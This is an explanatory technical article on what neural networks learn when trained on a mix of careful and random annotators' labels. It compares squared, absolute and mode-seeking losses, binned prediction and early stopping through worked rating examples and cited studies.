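# What neural networks learn from a mixture of reliable and random annotators

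## What is being asked, and what could the network do?

Supervised machine learning trains a model on examples that people have labelled. For instance, a company that wants to score product reviews for quality can pay people to rate a few thousand of them, then train a neural network to predict the ratings of the rest. Some of these people, called annotators or raters, read each review and give a considered answer, while others click on any answer to collect the fee. The company often ends up with both kinds of label mixed together and no good way to tell them apart.

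A network trained on a mixture of careful and careless labels could learn the careful answers, learn something between the two, or memorize the careless ones, and it isn't obvious which will happen. The fair comparison is with a clean-trained model, which is the same network trained the same way on only careful labels. The question has some practical importance because developers of large language models also rely on paid human judgements. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) places the crowdworkers who supply these judgements on a scale from an ideal annotator, through a random clicker, to an adversary who tends to pick the worse of two options.

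### Some vocabulary

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable values, called weights. It takes an item's features, such as the words in a review, and produces a prediction. The task is called regression if the prediction is a number, such as a house price or a rating, and classification if it is a category.

Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is. Regression usually uses squared error, which is the difference between the prediction and the label, multiplied by itself. For a prediction of 8, the squared error is 1 when the label is 9 and 36 when the label is 2, so a few labels far from the predictions can account for most of the total error. Gradient descent calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce that total, changes all the weights slightly, and repeats.

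The labelled examples that drive these changes form the training set. Each step normally uses a small batch of them, and an epoch is one full pass through the set. In the example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, an epoch of 1,000 examples in batches of 50 takes 20 steps. A network can overfit, meaning that it does well on its training examples but badly on others, so practitioners check its predictions on a held-out set of examples not used for training. Early stopping means ending training when error on the held-out set begins to rise, even though error on the training set is still falling.

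### Where the labels come from

Write x for an item's features, f\*(x) for its true value and y for the label it receives. Each label arises in one of two ways:

$$y = \begin{cases} f^*(x) + \varepsilon & \text{with probability } p \\ u & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

Here ε is a small error with mean zero and variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean), and u is a random draw, independent of x, with mean m and variance s². Reliable annotators answer according to the top line and random annotators according to the bottom one, and p is the share of labels that come from reliable annotators. The network receives x and y, but not p or any information about who supplied a label or which line produced it.

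Crowdsourcing researchers have long divided annotators into reliable and random ones. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) defines a "spammer-hammer" model, in which hammers answer every yes-or-no question correctly and spammers answer at random. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) presents a related model, in which each training label either follows a shared rule or is random, and nothing in the data marks which. Labels in both models take only two values. Ratings can have values in between, so a network can predict a compromise that no annotator gave.

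The running example has ratings from 0 to 10 and p = 0.7. Random annotators pick uniformly from the whole scale, which makes m = 5 and s² = 100/12, or about 8.33. (*GPM* (2020), which presents a statistical model for judging annotators, simulates its "random" labellers in the same way.) Take an item whose true rating is 9. Ten annotators might answer like this:

| Label | 9.1 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 1.7 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
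|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (hidden from the network) | reliable | random | reliable | reliable | random | reliable | reliable | random | reliable | reliable |

These numbers are invented and tidier than a real sample would be, with exactly seven reliable labels and an average of exactly 7.8 across all ten. The eighth label is a random answer that happens to be close to the true value. Nobody could tell from the number alone that it is random, and it does no harm for this item.

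In many datasets, each item gets only one label. The ten labels would then belong to ten different items with nearly the same features and true rating. This changes little, because a network that gives similar outputs for similar inputs pools their labels.

The example's 30% share of random annotators is probably high. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets with known spammers, who made up 19 of 123 annotators (15%) in one and 40 of 207 (19%) in the other. The assumption that random annotators choose uniformly seems shakier. Most of those spammers spread their answers much as everyone else did, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat a single answer. The label model still covers repeated answers, because someone who answers 2 to everything ignores the item as completely as someone who answers at random, so only m and s² need to change.

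### Three predictions for the same item

Suppose the trained network now meets a new item with features like these and a true rating of 9.

The network might predict about 9. To do so, it would have to discount labels like 1.7 and 4.2, that is, infer that they probably came from random annotators and give them less weight. A person looking at the ten labels does this almost without thinking, since eight are close together and two are far off. Gradient descent on squared error may or may not lead the network to do the same.

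The network might predict about 7.8, which is the conditional mean, the average of all the labels that items with these features would receive (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 5). The gap between 9 and 7.8 is called shrinkage. Shrinkage pulls predictions towards the random annotators' average of 5, so an item with a true rating of 2 would get a prediction of 2.9, and an item with a true rating of 5 would stay at 5.

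The prediction might instead depend on individual random labels, which is memorisation. A network with enough weights can fit every training label exactly, which is called interpolation, and it will then return 1.7 for a training item labelled 1.7. Its output for a similar new item is harder to predict. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, studied the extreme case in which no labels are reliable. They randomly labelled every training photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection with ten categories, and trained 20 networks from different random starting weights. By the end of training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training photographs. On new photographs, they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. A rating network trained only on random labels might give the new item a 9 in one training run and a 4 in the next.

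Memorising a label doesn't have to do this kind of damage. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes a simple learner that returns the stored label for any item in its training set and takes a majority vote among similar training items for any other. It stores every random label exactly, but hardly any of them affect its predictions on new items. The equivalent for ratings would return 1.7 for the unlucky training item and about 7.8 for its neighbour. Whether a network has memorised its labels and whether it predicts well on new items are therefore separate questions. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) tracks both through training by measuring error on the randomly labelled training items and error on new items.

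### Which errors average out?

Averaging over more data removes the scatter in annotators' labels but doesn't shift their centre. The common reassurance that noise averages out with enough data is therefore true for some annotators, those whose labels centre on the right answer, and badly misleading for others.

Suppose two people rate items whose true rating is 9. One is honest but sloppy, and says 8 about as often as 10. The other never looks at the items. Over a thousand ratings each, the sloppy annotator's average will be very close to 9, and the other's will be close to 5. Averaging removes the scatter in both cases, but the second person's average reflects only how they click, not the items. If people like that supply 30% of the labels, the overall average stays 1.2 points too low however many labels the company buys.

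Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018), in *Noise2Noise*, encountered both kinds of error while training networks to clean up images. They pointed out that under squared error, the best prediction stays the same if random numbers replace the correct targets, provided those numbers have the right average for each input. This let them train on grainy pictures with no clean originals as targets. Ordinary grain is like the sloppy annotator because its errors centre on zero. A network trained on targets with this grain scored 31.61 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, against 31.63 for one trained on clean targets.

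They also tried a corruption in which each pixel either kept its colour or took a random one from the full range. This is the label model above with colours in place of ratings. Training with squared error now gave pictures shifted heavily towards grey, because grey is the average of all colours, just as 5 is the average of all ratings.

An annotator rating an item that deserves a perfect 10 can only err downwards, so at the ends of a scale even a reliable annotator's ratings don't centre on the true score. Lehtinen and colleagues note the same problem for overexposed pixels. In the running example, reliable annotators err by only a few tenths of a point, so this hardly matters except for items right at the ends.

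The word "random" can refer to different kinds of error. In *Regression Learning with Multiple Noisy Oracles*, Ristovski, Das and colleagues describe one annotator as totally random, but simulate it by adding a very large error to the true value. On their house-price data, the error had a standard deviation of 2,000, against 300 and 400 for the other two annotators. The random annotator's individual answers are nearly useless, but they are still correct on average.

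Errors that centre on the truth also make a model less accurate when data is scarce. In that dataset of 107 houses, a model trained on the plain average of the three annotators' labels explained 44% of the variation in the true prices, while one trained on the true values explained 76%. More houses would narrow that gap, because the errors average out. When annotators ignore the item, more data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average.

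### Two meanings of "training longer"

Training longer can mean training the network on new examples, each with a newly collected label, or making more passes (epochs) over the examples it already has. Both take more steps of gradient descent, so they look alike on a chart with steps on the horizontal axis.

With random annotators, fresh and repeated examples have quite different effects. A fresh example near the item above brings a new label, and if that label is random, it is as likely to be 8 as 2. Over many examples these random differences cancel, leaving the pull towards 5. A repeated example keeps the same label, so each pass over the item labelled 1.7 pushes the network a little further towards reproducing 1.7.

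Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, asked how much larger a dataset would have to be for one pass over it to match several passes over the original. For the first few passes, each extra pass helps about as much as adding another dataset of the same size. The benefit then levels off, later for large datasets than for small ones, and the remaining error depends on the number of distinct examples. They proved this for linear regression (predictions that are weighted sums of the features) and found the same pattern when training language models. However, the label errors in their regression all have mean zero, so the result describes how fast scatter shrinks and doesn't apply to the pull towards 5.

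The distinction used to matter less for language models, because most made a single pass over their training text. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), the debate has since moved from whether to reuse data to how. Reusing data also gives a network the opportunity to memorise it. Attri and Guth measured how many times a network had to be shown each photograph before it matched 95% of the training labels. For large datasets, their fitted curves levelled off at about 10 presentations with true labels and about 35 with random ones.

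## What does the network converge to, and how does the loss function decide it?

If the company has an unlimited supply of fresh labels, its network never sees the same label twice, so it can't memorise any, and the random variation in the labels averages out. If the network can also give any prediction for any kind of item, what it converges to depends on the loss function, the formula that turns the gap between a prediction and a label into a penalty. When some annotators answer at random, squared error gives the wrong answer for nearly every item, while some less common loss functions give the right one.

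### Squared error leads to the average label

Take all the items with features x, and let z be the network's prediction for them. In the notation of the label model, the conditional mean of their labels, written μ(x), is

$$\mu(x) = p\,f^*(x) + (1-p)\,m$$

To find the prediction with the lowest average squared error, split the gap between prediction and label into two parts, z − y = (z − μ) + (μ − y), and square it. The square contains a cross term, 2(z − μ)(μ − y), which averages to zero because the labels y average μ. This leaves

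$$E\big[(z-y)^2 \mid x\big] = (z-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y \mid x)$$

where E means the average over all labels such items would receive. The prediction has no effect on the variance term, and the other term is zero only when z = μ. So the best prediction under squared error is the conditional mean, whatever the shape of the label distribution. Tachella and Davies (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data*, a review of ways to train image-reconstruction networks without clean examples, prove the same result for whole images.

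A result about one kind of item can carry over to a flexible enough network trained on many kinds, even though the network uses the same weights for every item. Lehtinen and colleagues point out that the total loss is an average of separate losses, one for each input. Such a network can therefore minimise the total by minimising each loss separately.

Subtracting the true value gives the bias:

$$\mu(x) - f^*(x) = (1-p)\,\big(m - f^*(x)\big)$$

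In the running example, this makes the prediction 1.2 too low for a true rating of 9, 0.9 too high for a 2, and correct for a 5.

Under squared error, each label pulls the prediction toward itself in proportion to its distance, so suspicious labels are not discounted. Suppose the network predicts 9 for the ten labels in the earlier table. The eight labels near 9 pull the prediction up or down by a few tenths each and almost cancel, while the labels 1.7 and 4.2 pull it down by 7.3 and 4.8. The two labels a person would ignore therefore have nearly all the influence, and the prediction falls until the pulls balance at 7.8.

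Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, start from the same mixture of labels and split the average loss into a part from the clean labels and a part from the random ones. For squared error, their split comes to

$$p\,\big(z-f^*(x)\big)^2 + (1-p)\,(z-m)^2 + \text{constant}$$

Training on the mixture is equivalent to training on the true rating with a weight of 70% and on the random annotators' average with a weight of 30%.

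Replacing squared error with a similar loss function may not help. According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), the mean is the best prediction for a family of loss functions called Bregman functions. Squared error is the most familiar member, and the others all produce the same shrinkage.

### Why held-out labels don't reveal the problem

The variance of the labels around the conditional mean has three sources:

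$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = p\,\sigma^2 + (1-p)\,s^2 + p(1-p)\,\big(f^*(x)-m\big)^2$$

The variance of an item's labels comes from the reliable annotators' small errors, the random annotators' scatter, and the distance between the two groups' averages. If the reliable annotators' errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, which is about right for the labels in the table, an item with a true rating of 9 has a variance of 0.04 + 2.50 + 3.36 = 5.90. An item with a true rating of 5 has a variance of 2.54, because the two groups have the same average.

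For items with a true rating of 9, the lowest average squared error a network can reach on labels from this pool is 5.90, which it gets by predicting 7.8. A network that correctly predicted 9 would have an error of 5.90 + 1.2², or 7.34. If the company checks its networks against held-out labels from the same annotators, it will therefore prefer the one that predicts 7.8. It needs some labels it can trust to detect the shrinkage.

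Averaging N independent labels for the same kind of item divides the variance by N, so the squared error from scatter is 5.90/N, while the squared bias stays at 1.44. With five or more labels, the squared bias is the larger of the two.

Experiments on real data are at least consistent with this. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression*, corrupted 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the training labels in several datasets with noise meant to imitate annotator and web-crawling errors. An ordinary network predicting clothing prices had an average error 9%, 18%, 27% and 36% higher than when trained without the noise. For a network estimating ages from photographs, the increases were 16%, 32%, 53% and 76%. Under the bias formula, the bias also grows in proportion to the random share, so shrinkage would produce roughly the near-straight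 line seen for prices. But memorisation also raises the error, and these totals don't separate the two effects.

### What the shrunken predictions still get right

Shrinkage does less damage if the company only wants to rank the reviews. As long as p is the same for every review, the conditional mean is a straight-line function of the true rating with slope p, so a better review always gets a higher prediction.

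The company can also undo the squeeze if it knows p and m:

$$f^*(x) = \frac{\mu(x) - (1-p)\,m}{p}$$

For a prediction of 7.8, this gives (7.8 − 1.5)/0.7 = 9. A company that wrongly believed p to be 0.8 would get 8.5, which is still closer to 9 than 7.8 is. A company can find the correction by having an expert rate a few dozen items and fitting a straight line between the expert's ratings and the network's. Dividing by p also magnifies the network's other errors, here by a factor of about 1.4.

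All of this depends on p being constant, and there are ordinary reasons why it might not be. The same person might read short reviews carefully and click at random on long ones. Suppose a long review deserves a 9 but only half of its labels are reliable, while a short one deserves an 8 and 90% of its labels are reliable. The predictions are

- long review: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.0
- short review: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7

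A worse review can outrank a better one when some reviews are rated more carefully than others. A prediction lies p × (f\*(x) − m) away from the random annotators' average, so the network can't separate how good an item is from how carefully people rated it. If the random annotators average 5, a review that deserves a 7 and was read by every annotator gets the same prediction, 7.0, as a review that deserves a 9 and was read by only half of them. Applying the same correction to every item doesn't fix this, because it doesn't change their order. The network can still tell good reviews from bad ones, because items on opposite sides of 5 can't switch order. Its ranking is least reliable among items on the same side, which is a problem for a company looking for its best reviews.

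### Absolute error leads to the middle label

Absolute error is the distance between prediction and label, |z − y|. Raising the prediction slightly increases the error by the same small amount for every label below it and decreases the error by that amount for every label above it. Moving the prediction toward the side with more than half the labels therefore reduces the total error, so the best prediction is the median, with half the labels on each side.

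A label of 1.7 now has no more influence on the prediction than one of 8.8. The ten labels in the table have a median of 8.95 and a mean of 7.8. For the full mixture at p = 0.7, the median is about 8.9. Most random labels fall below 9, which moves the median slightly towards the lower end of the reliable cluster.

This works because reliable labels are the majority when p is above 0.5, so the median must lie among them however the random annotators answer. Below that, the result depends on the item and on how the random annotators answer. If their answers are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the true rating is 9, the median falls below the reliable labels once p drops below about 0.44. At p = 0.4, random labels make up 60% of the total, so the median is the rating z where 0.6 × z/10 = 0.5, and the network predicts about 8.3. With squared error, it would predict 6.6.

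The table shows how predictions for an item with a true rating of 9 change with the reliable share. The last column is for a loss function minimized by predicting the most common label, or mode.

| Reliable share p | Squared error (mean) | Absolute error (median) | Mode-seeking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.7 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| 0.4 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
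| 0.1 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 9.0 |

The decline in the median column is gentle partly because the random annotators spread their answers out. If they all answered 2 instead, the median would still be about 8.9 at p = 0.7, but it would be 2 at p = 0.4.

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Noise2Noise Revisited*, compared the two loss functions on networks trained to remove grain from photographs. When they replaced 5% of the pixels in the training targets with extreme values, the network trained with squared error lost 1.04 decibels of image quality at a medium level of grain, while the one trained with absolute error lost 0.07. Without the extreme values, the choice of loss function mattered much less. The errors from the grain were symmetric around the truth, so the mean and median nearly coincided, and absolute error was ahead by less than a decibel.

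The Huber loss is a compromise that behaves like squared error for small gaps and like absolute error for gaps beyond a threshold. With a threshold of 1 point, a network trained with it would predict about 8.7 in the running example at p = 0.7. The threshold has to suit the scale of the labels. Shang and colleagues also tried the conventional threshold of 1 on pixel values that ran only from 0 to 1. No gap reached that threshold, so the network performed almost exactly like one trained with squared error.

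Reliable annotators' errors average zero by definition, which is enough for squared error to recover the truth, but absolute error also requires their median to be zero. Suppose careful annotators rate half a point too high four times in five and 2 points too low the rest of the time. Their errors average zero, so squared error would recover the truth from their labels, while absolute error would settle half a point too high. Something like this may happen with real photographs. Shang and colleagues trained networks on artificial grain and tested them on noisy smartphone pictures, where the network trained with squared error did better than the one trained with absolute error by 0.62 decibels.

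### Looking for the most common label

Even when reliable annotators are a minority, their labels agree with each other, while random labels are spread over the whole scale. At p = 0.1, labels very close to 9 are still nearly three times as dense as labels elsewhere, so a network trained with a loss function whose best prediction is the mode would predict the true rating.

For labels with a limited number of values, such as whole-number ratings, a loss of 1 for any wrong answer and 0 for the right one makes the most common answer the best prediction. For continuous labels, Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved that no loss function always has the mode as its best prediction, even if every distribution has a single peak. Their proof uses almost flat distributions, two of which can be nearly identical but have slight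 peaks in quite different places. Any loss function gives the two nearly the same average losses, so its best prediction can't reliably be the peak in both cases. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) shows that estimating some other set of quantities first and computing the mode from them doesn't solve the problem.

These proofs matter less in practice than they might seem to, because reliable annotators produce a tall, narrow peak and an approximate method only has to get close to it.

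A harder problem is training. A loss function that charges about the same for every large miss is nearly flat far from the peak, and gradient descent needs a slope to follow. Lehtinen and colleagues dealt with this by changing the loss during training. Their penalty is

$$\big(|z-y| + \epsilon\big)^{\gamma}$$

with ε a tiny constant, and they lowered γ steadily from 2 to 0. At γ = 2 this is squared error. It passes through absolute error at γ = 1, and as γ approaches 0, all misses cost nearly the same. The early stages presumably bring the prediction into the right region, and the later ones move it to the peak. They call the final stage an "L0" loss, and show mathematically that it finds a point slightly different from the true mode, though typically close to it.

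To ignore random labels completely, a loss function must give them the same average penalty whatever the network predicts. Lemire Paquin and colleagues proved that a smooth, convex loss function (one shaped like a bowl, with no separate dips to get stuck in) can do this only if it is a straight line in the prediction. Adjusting squared error to meet the condition leaves −zy, when the scale is shifted so that the random labels average zero. A straight line has no lowest point, so predictions would grow without limit unless there were an extra penalty on large weights. For a simple linear model with a fixed penalty of this kind, their formula for the weights implies that the mixed labels give weights p times as large as clean labels would, so the penalty brings the shrinkage back.

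### The closest experiment: *Noise2Noise*

The 2018 study by Lehtinen and colleagues is probably the best available test of these predictions, because they tried all three kinds of loss function on labels that nearly fit the model used here. Each training example paired a corrupted picture with a second, independently corrupted copy as the target. They kept adding new artificial noise to a large collection of photographs, so the network had an effectively endless supply of fresh labels.

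When errors were centred on the truth, squared error worked as well as the theory predicts. With noise that varies with brightness, as it does in low-light photography, the networks scored 30.57 decibels with noisy targets and 30.59 with clean ones, a near-tie like the one described earlier for ordinary grain. The training loss didn't fall as the networks improved, because no network can predict the random grain in a target it hasn't seen. A company watching its training loss would have the same problem, since most of the 5.90 in the running example would remain however well the network did.

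They then covered the pictures with random text in random sizes and colours. The text hid up to half the pixels during training and about a quarter in the tests. Training with squared error shifted the pictures towards medium grey, the average colour of the text. Training with absolute error removed the text, as expected, because most pixels still showed their original colour, so the median was close to it.

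The experiment with randomly coloured pixels, in which squared error turned the pictures grey, corresponds most directly to random annotators. The published example has 70% of the pixels randomised, so p = 0.3. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the formulas above give these predictions for white and black pixels:

| Loss function | White pixel (true value 1) | Black pixel (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
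| Squared error | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Absolute error | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Mode-seeking | 1 | 0 |

Training with absolute error produced good pictures when fewer than half the pixels were random, but beyond that it quickly began to shift dark and bright areas towards grey. The annealed L0 loss showed little bias even with 90% of the pixels randomised, because the correct colour was still the most common value.

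That last result may not carry over fully to practice. A company has a limited number of labels and usually trains on them repeatedly, so its network can memorise them. The random colours were also perfectly uniform, so no wrong answer was common enough to compete with the right one, whereas real careless annotators sometimes repeat one answer.

### When the most common label is the wrong target

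The network in these experiments sees only a corrupted version of the clean picture, and several clean pictures could have produced the same input. Tachella and Davies point out that, even with unlimited data, a mode-seeking loss finds the most common target for that input, which in general isn't the most common target for the clean picture. The two roughly agree only when the input leaves little doubt about what the clean picture was. They make the same point about absolute error and the median, and regard the exact conditions as an open question.

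The equivalent for ratings is a network whose features don't fully determine the true rating. This is common in practice, although the label model rules it out by giving each x a single true value f\*(x). Suppose that among reviews with the same features, 60% deserve a 9 and 40% deserve a 4. A model trained on clean labels with squared error would predict the average rating, 7.0. With random annotators at p = 0.7, squared error gives 6.4. A mode-seeking loss gives 9, which is right for most of these reviews and 5 points too high for the others.

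The average squared error against the true ratings is 6.0 for the clean-trained model, about 6.4 for the shrunken prediction and 10 for the mode. In this example, the loss function meant to be robust adds much more error than the random annotators did. It discards the less common true ratings along with the random labels because it cannot separate a minority of good reviewers' answers from noise. A mode-seeking loss is a good choice when the features determine the answer and the remaining disagreement comes from carelessness. When reliable labels for similar items differ for good reasons, a little shrinkage may cause less error.

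### Predicting a probability for every rating

Instead of choosing between the mean, the median and the mode before training, the company could train the network to predict the whole distribution of labels. It divides the scale into bins, for example by rounding every rating to a whole number, and the network gives a probability for each bin. The usual loss function for this is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the bin the label fell in. If a share π_k of the labels falls in bin k and the network gives that bin a probability q_k, the average loss is

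$$-\sum_k \pi_k \log q_k = -\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k + \sum_k \pi_k \log \frac{\pi_k}{q_k}$$

The last sum is never negative and is zero only when every q_k equals π_k. The loss is therefore lowest when the network reproduces the actual mixture, including the random labels.

For an item with a true rating of 9 at p = 0.7, the network would give a probability of about 70% to a rating of 9 and about 3% to most of the others. The average rating under these probabilities is still 7.8, but the most probable rating is the true one, 9. At p = 0.4, the average would be 6.6 and the most probable rating would still be 9.

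Decoding, the step that turns the probabilities back into a single number, now determines which number the network gives, as the loss function did before. *Hinge-Wasserstein* (2023) describes taking the most probable bin as a straightforward choice. *Building Bridges between Regression, Clustering, and Classification* (2025) describes taking the average of the bins' midpoints, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging loses the answer the network has learned by mixing it with the other bins, but the company can change the decoding without retraining anything.

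*Dual-Granularity Learning for Regression with Continuous Noisy Labels* (Guo, Wang and Yi, 2026) uses a rule in between, which averages only the smallest set of most probable bins that together hold at least 68% of the probability. In the running example, the bin for 9 holds just over 68% by itself, so the result would be 9. With fewer reliable annotators, the set would have to include some bins filled by random labels, and part of the shrinkage would return.

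Bin width also matters. *Deep Distribution Regression* (2019) notes that more bins capture finer detail but leave fewer labels in each, which makes the estimated probabilities less stable. Narrow bins can also make an answer that random annotators repeat the most probable one. Suppose the 30% of labels that are random are all 2s. With bins one point wide, the bin around 9 holds about 67% of the labels and is the most probable. With bins a tenth of a point wide, the reliable labels spread over a dozen or so bins, and the fullest holds about 11%. The bin for 2 is then the most probable, even though most of the annotators are reliable.

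Guo and colleagues also compared ordinary squared-error networks with binned ones at estimating people's ages from photographs with noisy labels. At the strongest noise level, binning cut the average absolute error from 10.25 years to 8.46, but the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, fell only from 13.43 to 13.06. At the weakest level, the absolute error fell from 8.13 to 7.79, but the root-mean-square error rose from 11.20 to 11.87. Binning seems to have made typical predictions more accurate without removing the large mistakes. The noise was bell-shaped error added to the true ages, so this isn't a direct test of random annotators. Because such errors centre on the true age, squared error caused little or no shrinkage for binning to remove, and the improvement in typical predictions probably had another cause.

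## Does longer training move predictions towards the truth or towards the average?

A flexible network trained with squared error on unlimited fresh labels eventually predicts the conditional mean. But real training runs are finite, so their predictions can also depend on what the network learns first. Because reliable annotators agree with each other and random ones don't, the network might learn the reliable answers first and drift towards the conditional mean only later. If so, a company could stop training before that drift and get predictions near 9.

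In the one case that can be solved exactly, with labels centred so that random answers average zero, the network's average prediction at every step of training is p times that of a model trained on clean labels, where p is the share of reliable labels. Longer training therefore moves predictions towards the truth, but only a fraction p of the way. Early stopping does not change that fraction, though it helps keep the network from fitting random errors in individual labels.

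### A network with an exact solution

Training is much easier to analyse if the network's features stay fixed and only the weight it gives each feature changes. A function k(x, x′), called the kernel, then describes the network completely. It measures how much a small training step on item x′ changes the prediction for item x. The kernel is large for two nearly identical reviews, so training on a label for one changes the prediction for both.

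Suppose there are n training items. Write y for the list of their labels, f_t for the list of predictions at time t, and K for the n-by-n table of kernel values between every pair of items. With squared error and very small steps, a setting called gradient flow, the predictions change at the rate

$$\frac{d f_t}{dt} = K\,(y - f_t)$$

The gap between an item's label and its prediction therefore pushes on the predictions for all similar items. If every prediction starts at zero, the gaps shrink as e^(−tK)y, which is the matrix version of exponential decay. Training time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. For any item x, new or old, the prediction is

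$$f_t(x) = k(x)^\top K^{-1}\left(I - e^{-tK}\right) y$$

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training item, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − e^(−tK))y gives the network's predictions on the training items at time t, and k(x)ᵀK⁻¹ extends those predictions to x. At t = 0 the bracket is zero, so the prediction is zero. As t grows, e^(−tK) approaches zero and the network comes to reproduce every training label, which is called interpolation.

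Boncoraglio and Zdeborová base their analysis of early stopping on this formula. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) gives the corresponding formula for linear regression.

Some real networks come close to this case. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proves that the wider a network's layers are, the more closely its training follows a fixed-kernel formula. The match is exact only at infinite width, but the paper reports excellent agreement for networks of practical size. Real networks also start from random predictions instead of zeros. This adds a term to the formula that doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the same for clean and mixed labels.

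### The same shrinkage at every moment

The formula is linear in the labels. It multiplies each label by a number that depends only on the items and the training time, then adds the results. A suspicious label therefore gets the same multiplier as a sensible one would in its place.

The rest of this argument is a short derivation from the formula, not a published theorem. Keep the items fixed and average over all the labels they might have received. The average label for item i is p f\*(x_i) + (1 − p)m. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so

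$$E[f_t(x)] = p\,E\big[f_t^{\text{clean}}(x)\big] + (1-p)\,m\,g_t(x)$$

where f_t^clean is the clean-trained model after the same training time on the same items, and g_t(x) is the prediction the network would make if every label were 1.

Shifting the scale so that m = 0 removes the last term. In the running example, the company would subtract 5 from every rating before training and add it back afterwards. What remains is

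$$E[f_t(x)] = p\,E\big[f_t^{\text{clean}}(x)\big]$$

This holds for any training time fixed in advance. For a new item with a true rating of 9, the average predictions at p = 0.7 would develop like this:

| Progress of the clean-trained model | Clean-trained prediction | Prediction from mixed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| A quarter of the way | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Halfway | 7.0 | 6.4 |
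| All the way | 9.0 | 7.8 |

With mixed labels, the prediction is always 70% as far from 5 as it would be with clean labels. It never rises above 7.8 and then falls back, so stopping training early would not improve it.

A company that doesn't know m can subtract the average of all its training labels instead. By the same derivation, each prediction's distance from that average is p times what it would be with clean labels.

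If the company doesn't shift the scale, early stopping can seem to help for some items. Suppose every prediction starts at 0. The prediction for an item with a true rating of 2 ends at 2.9, so it passes through the correct value during training. It is correct when every prediction has moved 69% of the way to its final value, but at that point the prediction for an item with a true rating of 9 is only 5.4. The first prediction is right only because the error from stopping early cancels the error in its final value.

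The closest published result comes from Boncoraglio and Zdeborová. Their labels are +1 or −1, and a share ε of them is random with mean zero. At every training time, their formula for how strongly predictions on new items line up with the true rule contains the factor 1 − ε, which is p in the notation used here. They don't discuss this factor as shrinkage, because they score only whether a prediction has the right sign.

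### An example with two patterns

The hopeful idea is partly right, because networks tend to learn what items have in common before they learn individual labels. The formula shows why. K breaks down into eigenvectors, which are patterns across the training items that the network learns independently. Each pattern has an eigenvalue s that sets how fast the network learns it, and by time t the network has fitted a share 1 − e^(−ts) of that pattern's component in the labels.

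Patterns that many similar items share have large eigenvalues. For example, clearly written reviews might get higher ratings. Patterns that give nearly identical items very different predictions have small eigenvalues, and the network needs these to reproduce a label of 1.7 on an item when similar items are labelled 9.

Take just two patterns, with p = 0.7 and m = 0. The fast pattern has eigenvalue 1 and a true coefficient of 10, meaning that the true ratings contain 10 units of it. The slow pattern has eigenvalue 0.01 and contains only noise. The formula gives:

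| Training time t | Fast pattern, clean-trained | Fast pattern, mixed labels | Share of slow-pattern noise fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 4.42 | 1% |
| 5 | 9.93 | 6.95 | 5% |
| 50 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 39% |
| 500 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 99% |

By t = 5 the network has learned almost everything it will learn about the fast pattern and hardly any of the noise in the slow one. That is a good time to stop training, but the coefficient is 6.95 rather than 9.93.

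Random annotators add noise to the labels, and the network takes a long time to fit the part of that noise that falls in the slow pattern. They also dilute the fast pattern, since only 70% of the labels follow it. The network learns the diluted pattern as quickly as it would have learned the full one, so the shrinkage is there from the start.

### What early stopping does achieve

Early stopping reduces variance, which is how much the predictions depend on the particular labels the company collected. *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning* (Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto, 2007) explains this by comparing two training runs that both start from zero. One uses the company's sample, and the other is an imaginary run on the whole population of labels. The population run converges to the conditional mean. The sample run stays close to the population run at first, then moves away from it,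 and often ends up fitting the sample exactly while making large errors on other data.

They proved that the population run gets closer to its target over time, while their upper limit on the gap between the two runs grows. Their stopping rule balances the two and allows longer training when there are more labels. But the target is the conditional mean, so even with perfectly timed stopping, training moves predictions towards 7.8 when the true rating is 9.

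The formulas of Ali and colleagues make it possible to put numbers on this trade-off. Suppose that label errors centre on the truth and have variance v, and that a pattern has eigenvalue s and true coefficient c. Measured on the training items, the expected squared error for that pattern is

$$c^2 e^{-2ts} + v\left(1-e^{-ts}\right)^2$$

The first term is the signal the network hasn't learned yet, and it falls to zero. The second is the noise it has fitted, and it grows. With random annotators whose answers average zero, the same calculation changes the first term:

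$$c^2\left(1-p+p\,e^{-ts}\right)^2 + v\left(1-e^{-ts}\right)^2$$

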